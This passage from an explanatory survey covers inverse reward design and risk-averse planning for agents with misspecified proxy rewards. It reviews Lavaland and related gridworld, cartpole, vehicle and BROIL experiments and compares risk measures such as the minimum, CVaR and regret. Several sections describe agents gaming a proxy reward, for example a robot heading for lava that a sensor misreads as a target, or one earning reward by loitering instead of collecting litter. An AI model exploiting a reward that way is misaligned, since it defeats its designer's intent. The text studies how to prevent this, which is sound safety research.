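After the subtraction, a trajectory's score under a sample is the log probability that a good but imperfect planner with that sample's weights would follow it. The best trajectories mostly determine the subtracted logarithm, so the agent in effect measures how far a plan falls short of the best alternatives under each sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as controlling, loosely, for the total reward available.

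If the two routes of the earlier example are the only trajectories, the scores, rounded to one decimal place, are as follows.

| Weight of the unseen terrain (u) | Reference value cᵢ | Short route, after subtraction | Long route, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 10.0 | 0.0 | −10.0 |
| −1 | 5.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| −20 | 0.0 | −14.0 | 0.0 |

The long route still wins, but its worst-case score is now −10 instead of 0, against −14 for the short route. That worst case is the sample in which the terrain is good and the robot wasted time going around it. If the lowest candidate for u were −15 instead of −20, the short route's worst case would be −9 and the agent would take it, even though the long route would still win on raw value, 0 to −9. An agent with this reference point therefore tries to avoid missed opportunities as well as harm, and a single very optimistic sample can lead it to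 cross dangerous terrain.

### How the planners compared

Before their main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried both kinds of minimum with all three reference points in two versions of their gridworld. One version was built to provoke side effects and the other to provoke reward hacking.

Whether the agent took the minimum at each step or over the whole trajectory mattered most, and the per-step version was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the agent has only a limited set of approximate samples. The per-step minimum needs, for each terrain, one sample that captures how bad that terrain could be, while the trajectory-wide minimum needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every terrain at once.

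A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose terrains A and B are each terrible with probability 0.2, independently, and the agent draws ten samples. There is about an 80% chance that at least one sample makes A terrible and at least one, perhaps a different one, makes B terrible, but about a 34% chance that at least one sample makes both terrible.

A simpler possible explanation is that the per-step minimum is more pessimistic by construction. On maps where the unfamiliar terrain is always harmful, a more pessimistic planner will tend to do better whatever the quality of its samples. Repeating the comparison with many more samples would help distinguish the two explanations. If the unseen weights are independent, a large enough sample will include a case where all of them are bad, and the gap between the versions should close.

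The training feature counts did best among the reference points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps. The test maps contained a new terrain, but the robot could usually still find a route much like those available in training. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation. In a test environment where no trajectory comes close to the training counts, this reference point would be much less appealing, since the agent would have no familiar behaviour to fall back on. The result fits Zhu and colleagues' advice to measure from whatever is most common in the data.

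Huang and colleagues object that taking the minimum per step or per trajectory may be too pessimistic. Their planner chooses a policy and then assumes the one reward function that is worst for that policy as a whole. This differs from a per-trajectory minimum when outcomes are random. Suppose a slippery junction sends the robot over either A or B with equal probability, and the samples are again (−10, +2) and (+2, −10). Taking the worst sample for each trajectory gives −10 whichever way the robot slides. Under either single sample, the expected reward is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 2 = −4. The designer has only one true reward, so if these two samples cover the possibilities, the correct worst case is −4 and the per-trajectory minimum is too pessimistic.

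However, assuming a single reward does not make an agent any more willing to enter unfamiliar terrain. Huang and colleagues gave their planner expert demonstrations from a 10-by-10 grid with four terrain types, then tested it on a 50-by-50 grid that added a fifth. The planner considered every reward function under which the expert's behaviour was close to optimal, and its policy avoided the fifth terrain completely. When a terrain is unseen, some candidate reward makes it very bad, and all these ways of taking the minimum will select that candidate. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) therefore criticise planning for the worst case itself, which can make a robot avoid red flooring because it could be lava.

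## Gridworld experiments with unseen terrain

The agent in the two-route example started with a given posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether an agent that has to compute the posterior from a proxy reward still avoids terrain its designer never considered. Their test domain, *Lavaland*, is a gridworld version of the story of Alice and Rob. Rob moves one cell at a time north, south, east or west, across dirt, grass, target and lava cells. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava.

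### Maps and measure

A random generator produces the maps, favouring layouts in which neighbouring cells match, so terrain comes in patches. It also penalises departures from a set terrain mix, so all test maps contain similar amounts of lava. Training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The ratio of dirt to grass is seven to three in both, so apart from the lava, the test maps are much like the surroundings the proxy was meant for.

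Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three robots by the share of runs in which each touched at least one lava cell. The literal optimiser plans with the proxy reward as written. The other two infer a posterior over reward functions and plan for the worst case. They differ only in how they approximate the normalising constant, with one using a sample of proxies and the other using the maximum-entropy formula.

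A robot that ignores lava will often avoid it by chance. If each cell independently had a 5% chance of being lava, a ten-cell path would touch at least one lava cell with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The probability is lower when lava occurs in patches, because a path that misses one lava cell tends to miss its neighbours too.

### Conditions with ready-made features

The experiment has four conditions. In the first, which tests for side effects, the robot has an indicator feature for each of the four terrains, including lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the proxy's weights uniformly at random, so a literal robot may avoid lava by luck or drive toward it. Because the training map has no lava, the posterior on lava's weight stays as wide as the prior, and some samples from it give lava a very low reward. In the paper's example map, the literal robot drives through the lava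 and the cautious one goes around it.

The second condition tests for reward hacking. The robot has two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target, which makes six features. On the training map the sensors always agree. On the test map, the first sensor registers lava as grass and the second registers it as a target.

Training behaviour reveals only the sum of the two sensors' weights for each terrain. Suppose these sums are 10 for a target and −3 for grass. Then the following candidates fit the training behaviour equally well.

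| How the weight is divided | Value of a real target | Value of a lava cell |
|---|---|---|
| All on the second sensor | 10 | 10 |
| Half on each sensor | 10 | 3.5 |
| All on the first sensor | 10 | −3 |

If the proxy relies on the second sensor, a literal robot values lava as much as a real target and goes to whichever is closer. A worst-case planner scores the real target at 10 and lava at −3, so it goes to the target, where both sensor readings agree. An agent that averaged the three candidates would value a lava cell at 3.5, more than ordinary dirt, and would cross it, so in this example the posterior alone would not keep the robot off the lava.

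### Conditions without a lava feature

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the first two conditions unrealistic, since they assume a feature that picks out terrain nobody planned for. In the other two, the terrain type is *latent*, meaning the robot never observes it directly. Instead, the robot observes 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a multivariate Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution whose mean and variance depend on the terrain. Lava has its own distribution, but the designer has forgotten that lava might exist.

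The designer wants the proxy to give +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and has two ways of building it:

- **Raw observations.** The designer collects 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target cells and uses linear regression to find the 50 weights that best reproduce the intended values.
- **Classifier features.** The designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attaches the intended values to the labels.

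With raw observations, the proxy gives lava a value that nobody chose. Suppose one of the 50 numbers is close to zero on all three familiar terrains and large on lava. Its weight has almost no effect on behaviour in training, so a reward function with a large negative weight on that number explains the proxy about as well as one with a positive weight. The agent only needs some posterior samples that give these unfamiliar numbers a low value to be cautious here, even if it has no concept of lava.

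### Results

In the first two conditions, both cautious robots touched lava less often than the literal optimiser. The results with raw observations followed much the same pattern. With classifier features, all three robots did considerably worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't say which approximation of the normalising constant works better. They present the results as bar charts without stating the percentages. The vertical axis stops at 40% for the first two conditions and at 80% for the two latent ones, which gives a rough idea of how much harder the last condition was.

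The literal robot does badly with classifier features because the classifier has to label every lava cell as dirt, grass or target. A single lava cell labeled as a target can attract the robot. If the classifier makes this mistake on 10% of lava cells, a map with ten lava cells has a 65% chance of containing at least one (assuming independent errors). With raw observations, a lava cell is less likely to have exactly the same value as a target.

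The cautious robots have a different difficulty. Their candidate rewards are linear in the raw observations but must account for the behaviour of a robot that planned over the classifier's labels, which are a non-linear function of those observations. The inference must therefore both find a linear reward that reproduces this behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward is. The first task is much easier when the proxy is already linear in the observations.

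The agent would do worse if it reasoned directly about the labels. A lava cell labelled as a target has exactly the same features as a real target, so every posterior sample would assign both the same reward, and even the most pessimistic planner would go to the lava. The agent needs the raw observations to distinguish them.

The method was weakest in the classifier condition. This is the most worrying result because that condition is closest to the story that motivates the method, in which Alice also builds her reward on a classifier's outputs. The cautious robots' difficulty came partly from restricting the candidate rewards to linear ones, though.

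The results for the first two conditions may also overstate how well the method works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had chosen their planner by comparing options on the same two kinds of features, so some of its success there could reflect that choice. The latent conditions are a fairer test because the team did not use them to choose the planner.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't state how many runs each bar represents. One conference reviewer asked what the error bars denoted, and the published paper doesn't explain them. Another reviewer called the environments "simple toy MDPs" suitable for a proof of concept, and wanted to see a real-world problem with a reward obtained from a person.

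### What lava contact leaves out

A robot that never moved from a safe starting cell would get a perfect score on this measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not report how often the robots reached the target or how many extra steps the cautious ones took, though their example maps show cautious robots reaching it.

The new terrain was also always harmful, so the measure could not penalise a robot for avoiding new terrain that its designer would have liked.

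The experiments compared inverse reward design only with the literal optimiser, which has no protection against lava. A comparison with a robot that plans for the average reward under the posterior would have separated the effect of the inference from that of worst-case planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also did not test a robot whose reward includes a penalty for side effects, or one with a simple rule against entering anything unfamiliar. In the first condition, a robot without a posterior could avoid all lava by staying off any cell whose indicator had never been active in training. In the latent conditions, the rule would require a statistical test for unusual observations, which might also do well. Inverse reward design should have an advantage over such rules when a novelty makes no difference to what the designer wants, but Lavaland contains no harmless novelties.

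### Expert behaviour in place of a proxy

Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with more new terrain and more information about the robot's path. Their agent learns from an expert on a 10-by-10 map with four terrains in equal shares, then plans on a 50-by-50 map with those four and a fifth, again in equal shares. The unseen terrain therefore covers a fifth of the larger map, four times the share it has in Lavaland, so the agent is less likely to avoid it by chance.

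The target is worth 10. In the reported results, the familiar terrains are worth −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1 per cell. The agent does not know these values, so it considers every set of weights under which the expert's policy comes within 0.5 of the best achievable reward. The baseline robot has the true weights for the familiar terrains and a weight for the fifth drawn at random between −1 and 0.

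Over 100 runs, the cautious policy never entered the fifth terrain, while the baseline sometimes crossed it. The baseline gives this new terrain a random weight, which makes it the least attractive of the five in half of all draws and the most attractive in only a tenth. This is less naive than leaving the terrain out of the proxy, which would give it a weight of zero and make the robot prefer it to all the others.

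Huang and colleagues also recorded how much of each path lay on each terrain. On the familiar terrains, the cautious robot's proportions closely resembled the expert's, so avoiding the fifth terrain had not made it indifferent among the other four, a result that Lavaland's measure could not have shown.

It is still unclear how much the planner loses by taking detours. Huang and colleagues kept only maps on which an optimal planner would reach the target under every reward consistent with the expert. This is reasonable for comparing routes, but it excludes maps where the new terrain might make the trip not worth taking.

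In a second version, the robot moved in a random direction 10% of the time, whatever action it chose. The cautious policy kept further away from the unseen terrain. If the four directions are equally likely, each step beside the terrain carries a 2.5% risk of slipping onto it, and twenty such steps carry a total risk of about 40%. A wider route takes a few more steps but removes most of this risk. Because its movement was unreliable, the robot still entered the unseen terrain occasionally under worst-case planning, though much less often than the baseline.

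The same method worked outside a gridworld. In *cartpole*, a standard control task, an agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. Huang and colleagues added two coloured zones to the track, blue from position −1.2 to 0 and yellow from 0.6 to 1.8. The agent earned +1 for each step it kept the pole up, and the zones added rewards it did not know about.

The agent learned about the zones from two experts. Expert A had practised with only the blue zone, which deducted 2 points per step, and expert B with only the yellow zone, which added 2 points per step. Both experts therefore tended to move right. The agent then had to balance the pole with both zones present.

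With only expert A's policy to learn from, the agent kept the cart in a narrow range slightly right of centre, between the two zones. It avoided blue because the expert did, and yellow because it had no information about that zone. When the agent also had expert B's policy, the cart ranged more widely and moved further right, into the yellow zone. Huang and colleagues tested the policies over 2,000 episodes and plotted where the cart spent its time.

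Unlike Lavaland, this experiment includes unfamiliar terrain that is good, the yellow zone. The cautious agent avoided it until it had evidence about it, although each step there would have earned 3 points instead of 1. After that evidence changed its behaviour towards yellow, the agent continued to avoid blue, which shows that its caution is specific to each type of terrain.

### A simulated vehicle and mud

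Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a more realistic navigation task in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*. They credit inverse reward design as the motivation, but their robot learns from a person's driving instead of a proxy reward. All the experiments ran in simulation, with a Clearpath Warthog, a four-wheeled ground vehicle, driving through a three-dimensional village with grass, asphalt, mud, buildings, trees and parked vehicles.

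A person drove the robot around a mud-free part of the village, staying almost entirely on asphalt. Each terrain's weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which makes 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The method computed a posterior probability for each function, then reduced the posterior to one weight per terrain so that an ordinary route planner could use the result.

The reduction depends on how uncertain each weight is. Ellis and colleagues measure this with normalised *entropy*, which is 0 when the weight is certain and 1 when all values are equally likely. If a terrain's entropy reaches a threshold, the robot plans for the worst case and gives that terrain the lowest weight in the posterior's range. Otherwise it uses the posterior mean.

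The experiments tested the method with two priors. A nearly uniform prior excluded only reward functions that valued every terrain equally, and an informed prior encoded assumptions about which terrains were better. The baseline, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, produced a single estimate of each weight with no measure of uncertainty. Each robot drove five times between fixed points in each of three scenarios.

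| Reward model | Scenario 1: time in mud, path length | Scenario 2: time in mud, path length | Scenario 3: time in mud, path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 20.9%, 335.8 | 0%, 436.0 | 0%, 454.6 |
| Bayesian, informed prior | 6.2%, 343.4 | 0%, 431.0 | 0%, 492.6 |
| Maximum-entropy baseline | 31.2%, 327.0 | 17.2%, 267.2 | 89.9%, 465.0 |

Both Bayesian models spent less time in mud than the baseline in every scenario, and none in two of the three. In the second scenario, the informed model's path was 61% longer than the baseline's, but in the third, the uniform model avoided the mud with a path slightly shorter than the baseline's. Ellis and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the informed model and the baseline in time in mud in all three scenarios, but in path length only in the second.

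The risk-averse part of the method was never used in these experiments, so their good results are not evidence for risk-averse planning. Ellis and colleagues set the entropy threshold at 0.99, and the entropy for mud was 0.981 under the uniform prior and 0.797 under the informed one. Both are below the threshold, so the robot used the average weight for every terrain. The averages for mud were −0.687 and −1.253. The baseline had never seen mud, so it left the weight at its starting value of 0.

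The robot therefore avoided mud mainly because mud's average weight was negative, and much of that came from the prior. The four permitted values, −2, −1, 0 and 1, average −0.5, so terrain starts with a negative average weight before there is any evidence about it. If the values had been symmetric around zero, mud's average would probably have been close to zero, and the robot would have had much less reason to avoid it. The informed prior made mud look even worse, which suggests that some of its success came from an assumption supplied in advance.

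Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have activated the worst-case rule under the uniform prior and set both mud and grass to −2, since the entropy for grass was 0.974. The robot would then have had no preference between mud and grass, even though it had encountered only grass. A demonstrator who stays on asphalt provides little information about how bad grass is, so the rule treats grass like unknown terrain.

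The simulation was also easier than real driving because the simulator correctly labeled the terrain in every part of the camera image. This avoided the perception errors that caused so much trouble in Lavaland's classifier condition. The robot mapped its surroundings before planning. The method needs a feature for any terrain whose weight is uncertain, and the robot already had one for mud.

### Tests from 2026

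Nobody appears to have published a replication of Lavaland in 2025 or 2026, or a larger test of worst-case planning with a posterior inferred from a proxy reward. Two papers from 2026 test parts of the idea.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a posterior over rewards from expert demonstrations. They evaluate policies that plan for the posterior mean and risk-sensitive policies that also use the posterior's uncertainty. The Lavaland experiments did not include a robot that plans for the posterior mean. The inference method also works at a larger scale than earlier Bayesian methods. They apply it to gridworlds, a simulated moon lander, highway driving and two Atari games, and train it on raw pixels.

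*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests what happens when an agent keeps a risk-averse rule but ignores its uncertainty. A simulated car crosses a 100-by-120 grid with a belt of hazardous cells twelve rows deep. The reward is known, but the car must estimate the chance of crashing in the belt from past observations. Each hazardous cell has a 1.2% chance of causing a crash, so the direct route of 91 steps ends in a crash about 13.5% of the time. A safe detour takes 136 steps. The direct route has a slightly higher expected return, 169.4 against 164, so only a risk-averse car has a reason to take the detour.

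One of the cars applied a risk-averse rule to a single best estimate of the crash probability, and it drove into the belt when there were few observations of the hazard. Eight observations of cells with a 1.2% crash rate will include no crash about 91% of the time, and an agent that takes such data at face value will conclude that the belt is safe. The car that avoided the belt at every level of uncertainty applied the same rule to a set of crash probabilities compatible with the data. A risk-averse rule can only guard against dangers that the agent still considers possible, so a reward posterior also has to keep some samples in which lava is bad.

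In all these experiments, either the experimenters generated the proxy themselves or the agent learned from something other than a proxy. Ratner and colleagues had people tune proxies, but their robots planned with the posterior mean. None of these studies combined a proxy written by a person with worst-case planning on terrain that person had not foreseen.

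## How the risk measure sets the amount of caution

A risk measure turns the spread of a plan's possible values into one score. The cautious robots in Lavaland all used the minimum, scoring a plan by its lowest sampled value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a simple approach and leave other risk measures to future work. Replacing the minimum with another measure can reverse the agent's decision even though its beliefs stay the same.

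### The two routes under different measures

In the two-route example, the short route is worth 10, 5 or −14, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The long route is worth 0 in every case.

| Risk measure | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2 | 0 | Short |
| Minimum | −14 | 0 | Long |
| Mean minus 0.02 × variance | 0.8 | 0 | Short |
| Mean minus 0.05 × variance | −1.3 | 0 | Long |
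| VaR, worst 10% | −14 | 0 | Long |
| VaR, worst 25% | 5 | 0 | Short |
| CVaR, worst 20% | −14 | 0 | Long |
| CVaR, worst 50% | −2.6 | 0 | Long |
| CVaR, worst 80% | 0.25 | 0 | Short |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 14 | 10 | Long |

A *mean-variance* score is the mean reward minus k times the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The short route's variance is 69.4, so the agent switches to the long route once k exceeds 2.2 / 69.4, or about 0.032. That threshold depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplied every reward by ten, the mean would grow tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so the threshold would fall to about 0.0032. A value of k that works for one task is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

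Variance also counts unusually high rewards as risk. Suppose k is 0.03, so that the agent slightly prefers the short route, and the highest candidate value for u then rises from +4 to +40. The short route is now better under that candidate and unchanged under the others. Yet its variance rises to 389, its score falls to 9.4 − 11.7 = −2.3, and the agent takes the long route.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a score that avoids this fault, an exponential utility:

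score = −(1/a) log E[exp(−a × value)]

For small positive a, this score is close to the mean minus a/2 times the variance, but raising any of a plan's possible values always raises its score. In the example, the agent switches to the long route when a exceeds about 0.054.

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the value that a plan falls below only with a stated small probability. For the worst 10%, the short route's VaR is −14. For the worst 25% it is 5, because the chance of a lower value is 20%. VaR does not measure how far below it the worst values lie. If the worst candidate for u were −2,000 instead of −20, the VaR for the worst 25% would still be 5, and the agent would still take the short route, although even an agent planning for the mean would avoid it.

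VaR can also discourage an agent from spreading its risk. Suppose two unseen terrains each have an independent 8% chance of being terrible. A route over only one of them passes a VaR test at the 10% level, because 8% is below the cutoff. A route that crosses a little of both fails, because the chance that at least one is terrible is about 15%.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is a plan's average value over the worst cases that make up a chosen share of the probability, so it depends on how bad those cases are. For the short route, the worst 50% includes the −14 outcome, which has probability 0.2, and 0.3 of the probability of the outcome worth 5. The average is (0.2 × −14 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.5 = −2.6. The agent prefers the long route until the share exceeds 76%. At a share of 100%, CVaR equals the mean, and as the share shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum.

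*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses an equivalent definition, in which the share determines how far the agent allows for its own probabilities being wrong. An adversary reassigns the probabilities to make the plan look as bad as possible, but may not multiply any of them by more than one over the share. With the worst 50%, the adversary can at most double the probability that u is −20, from 0.2 to 0.4. The remaining 0.6 goes to the outcome worth 5, and the expected value is again −2.6. With the worst 76%, the adversary can raise the probability of −20 only to 0.26, just enough to make the routes equal.

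### Minimising the largest regret

The regret criterion compares each plan with the best plan for the same reward function. The short route has a largest regret of 14, when u is −20 and the agent should have gone round. The long route has a largest regret of 10, when u is +4. A planner that minimises the largest regret therefore takes the long route, but the margin is much smaller than in worst-case planning. If the planner can randomise, it takes the short route with probability 10/24, or 42%, and its expected regret is 5.8 whether u is +4 or −20.

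*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives a reason to prefer regret to the minimum. It describes agents trained in simulated mazes, where a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in one corner and an adversary chooses the layouts. When the adversary looks for layouts with low returns, the mouse cannot reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes it selects under most training conditions, compared with about 18% in an ordinary sample of mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agent learns nothing from an unsolvable maze, and the regret there is zero because no policy could do better. A reward posterior can contain a similar sample, under which every available plan is terrible. The minimum may then depend entirely on that sample, while regret gives it little influence.

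Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy close to the minimax-regret optimum is equally close to the best policy for any later mix of layouts. The guarantee assumes that the agent can observe which layout it is in. An agent with a reward posterior cannot observe which reward is true, so some regret is unavoidable. In the two-route example, even the randomising planner cannot reduce the largest expected regret below 5.8.

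Regret has a further oddity, which is that a route the agent would never take can change its choice between the others. Add a third route with five dirt cells and five cells of the unseen terrain, worth 25, 0 or −95. If u is +4, the best available value is now 25 instead of 10. The long route's largest regret rises to 25 and the short route's only to 15, so the agent switches to the short route across terrain that may be lava. (The third route has a largest regret of 95.)

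### The number of samples is a hidden setting

In worst-case planning, the number of posterior samples acts as a setting for caution. Suppose a lava-like weight has a probability of 1%. Ten samples have a 9.6% chance of including it (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and 100 samples have a 63% chance. A 95% chance requires about 300 samples.

In the two-route example, the dangerous candidate has a probability of 0.2, so ten samples miss it about 11% of the time. An agent that drew ten fresh samples before each trip would take the short route on roughly one trip in nine and the long route on the rest, even though its posterior stayed the same.

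For a continuous posterior, the probability of a value below the lowest of N samples is 1/(N + 1) on average. The minimum of 10 samples is therefore a noisy estimate of VaR for the worst 9%, and the minimum of 100 samples is one for the worst 1%. If the posterior is normal, the lowest sample is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean with 10 samples, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000. Adding samples to make the inference more accurate therefore also makes the robot more cautious.

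With CVaR and VaR, the planner sets the amount of caution by choosing what share of the worst outcomes to consider, and extra samples only make the estimate more accurate. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) estimates VaR by sorting the values from n posterior samples and taking the one at the required position. CVaR is then the average of the values beyond it. The estimate still needs enough samples in the tail. The worst 5% of 2,000 samples is 100 samples, but the worst 5% of ten is half a sample, so CVaR is again just the minimum. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore increase the sample size as the risk level becomes more extreme.

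### Blending the mean with the worst cases

Brown and colleagues find fault with both extremes. Planning for the mean can be reckless, and planning only for the worst cases can produce a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Their method, BROIL (Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning), gives each policy the score

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR

and chooses the policy with the highest score. At λ = 1 the agent plans for the mean, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst share. BROIL accepts any distribution over rewards, including a posterior from inverse reward design.

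In the two-route example, with CVaR over the worst 20%, the short route scores 2.2λ − 14(1 − λ), which exceeds 0 only when λ is above 0.86. An operator who set λ to 0.5, expecting a plan halfway between bold and cautious, would get the same route that worst-case planning chooses.

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on *machine replacement*, a standard factory maintenance problem. A machine ages through four states, and in each the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. The cost of replacement follows a bell curve. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. The agent had no demonstrations, only these cost distributions as a prior, from which Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions. They used CVaR over the worst 1% of these samples, or 20 reward functions.

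At λ = 1 the agent never replaced anything. As λ fell, it began to replace parts sometimes, and at λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest state and did so with some probability in the two states before that. Brown and colleagues report that a small reduction in expected value brought a large improvement in the tail. Randomising probably helps here because both actions have uncertain costs, and a mixture limits exposure to either. It would not raise CVaR in the two-route example, where only one route is uncertain.

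The second experiment used a gridworld with white and red cells, each with an unknown cost, and an exit in the bottom right corner. The agent saw one demonstration, which stayed on white cells all the way to the exit. This suggested that red was worse than white, but not by how much. It also didn't show what to do in the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 posterior samples and used CVaR over the worst 5%.

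One version scored a policy by its absolute return, and the other by its return minus the demonstrator's. The second measure is called *baseline regret*, though it measures the gap to the demonstrator, not to the best plan. At λ = 0, the absolute version took a shortcut through a red cell, while the baseline version avoided red completely. An invented example with two samples shows why. The shortcut crosses one red cell and three white ones, while the detour and the demonstration each cross seven white cells.

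| | White −10, red −12 | White −1, red −8 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, absolute | −42 | −11 | −42 |
| Detour, absolute | −70 | −7 | −70 |
| Shortcut, minus demonstration | +28 | −4 | −4 |
| Detour, minus demonstration | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When risk is measured on absolute return, the worst sample gives white cells a large penalty, so the agent keeps its path short even if that means crossing red. Subtracting the demonstrator's return cancels most of the penalty for white cells, since the demonstrator incurred it too. The remaining risk is that red is much worse than white. The baseline version therefore works like the reference point based on training feature counts, which gave the best results in Lavaland. To avoid unfamiliar terrain, the agent needs a suitable reference point as well as a small λ.

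Brown and colleagues also compared BROIL with two older methods. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which does not account for risk, sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit. LPAL, a worst-case method, stayed off red but was also designed to match the demonstrator's feature counts exactly, so its policy was highly random and did not always finish quickly. Both versions of BROIL outperformed these methods across the posterior.

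### Larger tasks

The original BROIL needs a finite list of states and a known world model. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements by using *policy gradients*, which improve a policy in small steps. At each step, the agent collects trajectories, computes their value under every sampled reward, and finds the sampled rewards under which its current policy does worst. It then adjusts the policy to raise a blend of the average value and the value under those worst rewards. The agent needs no extra experience because it reuses the same trajectories for every sampled reward.

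Three tasks tested the method with a given prior. In the first, a cartpole task, the reward was the cart's position multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 0.2. The left of the track was better on average but could earn negative reward, while the centre always earned about zero. In the second, a navigation task, a robot could cut through a grey region whose bonus was −500 or −40 (5% each), 0 (20%), +40 (30%) or +50 (40%). (The paper's formula has the opposite sign, but its text makes clear that crossing is meant to be good on average.) The mean bonus is +5, while the average over the worst 10% is −270. In the third, a robot arm reached for a target near a region that was probably good but possibly harmful.

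Lowering λ made the agent more cautious in all three. The navigating robot went straight through the grey region at high λ, partly avoided it at 0.45 and almost entirely avoided it at low values. But at λ = 0 it did worse than at 0.2 on both the mean and CVaR. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training when the agent learns only from the tail.

In further tasks, the agent inferred its posterior from a person's preferences between pairs of demonstrations. One baseline, Bayesian REX, used the same kind of posterior but planned for the mean, a comparison that the Lavaland experiments lacked.

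| Task and measure | Mean and CVaR combined | Mean only |
|---|---|---|
| Litter collection: pieces collected | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Litter collection: steps in the forbidden area | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Robot arm: steps in the unfamiliar region | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| Robot arm: steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 |

The litter result is unusual because caution made the robot do more of its task. Three preference pairs left it unclear whether the person cared about collecting litter or about staying in the white area where the litter lay. The mean reward valued both about equally, so a robot could earn reward under it by staying in the white area. But many of the sampled rewards gave the white area a negative weight, so a robot that also had to do well under those had to collect litter. Caution could protect an agent against reward hacking in the same way.

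The arm task is closer to Lavaland. No demonstration entered the unfamiliar region, so its reward weight ranged from −1 to +1 in the posterior. The mean weight happened to be positive, and the planner that used the mean often entered the region. The results behind these averages vary widely, with a standard deviation of 35 steps for the average of 13.5, and they come from only three training runs. On the Atari game Boxing, the combined method scored 23.9, compared with 1.7 for the best of five alternatives.

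### Strong and mild caution in a small gridworld

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) compares risk measures within inverse reward design. It is a small, single-author study on 12-by-12 grids, and its agent also learns by asking a simulated designer questions. The agent scores each state in one of four ways: the mean reward minus the variance, the mean minus 100 times the variance, the minimum over 10 posterior samples, or the minimum over 100.

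Subtracting the variance with a coefficient of 1 gave the best combination of low regret and low variance, and led to the optimal policy soonest. On one example map, the agent that used a coefficient of 100 and the agent that used the minimum over 100 samples both stayed close to the start. Liampas calls this *blindness to success*, meaning that an agent gives up its goal to stay somewhere predictable.

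Mild caution beat strong caution on these maps, but the comparison doesn't show that variance is a better risk measure than the minimum, because a coefficient of 1 is mild only relative to the size of the rewards in this gridworld. The planner also subtracts a separate variance for each state, which understates the risk of a long crossing. If ten cells share one uncertain weight with variance v, their total has a variance of 100v, but the ten separate variances add up to only 10v. This might explain why the stronger penalty did not produce the least variable returns, since a robot that stays on a few cells collects the same uncertain rewards repeatedly.

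### How much depends on the posterior

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the quality of the posterior can matter more than the choice between the mean and CVaR. Bajgar and colleagues planned on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds, after five short demonstrations in each. They used posteriors from a slow sampling method that is close to exact, their own faster approximation, and an older approximation called AVRIL. AVRIL was overconfident, with 90% intervals that contained the true reward in only 52% of states. Scores are scaled so that a random policy earns 0 under the true reward and the best possible policy earns 100.

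| Posterior | Planner | True reward | Posterior mean | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Near-exact | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Fast approximation | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Fast approximation | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

The last two columns show each policy's scores under the near-exact posterior. When the agent planned with that posterior, switching from the mean to CVaR raised its score in the worst 10% by 2.2 points, which is about the size of the standard errors, and lowered its average score by 4.4. With the fast approximation, the switch raised the worst 10% by only 0.7 points and lowered the average by 16.8, so most of the agent's caution was wasted because of errors in the tail of the approximate posterior. With AVRIL's posterior, planning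 with the mean produced a policy worse than random, and planning with CVaR produced a mediocre one.

These gridworlds probably understate how much CVaR can help with unseen terrain. Each state had its own independent reward, so good and bad surprises along a path tend to cancel. In Lavaland, every lava cell has the same weight, so the surprises add up.

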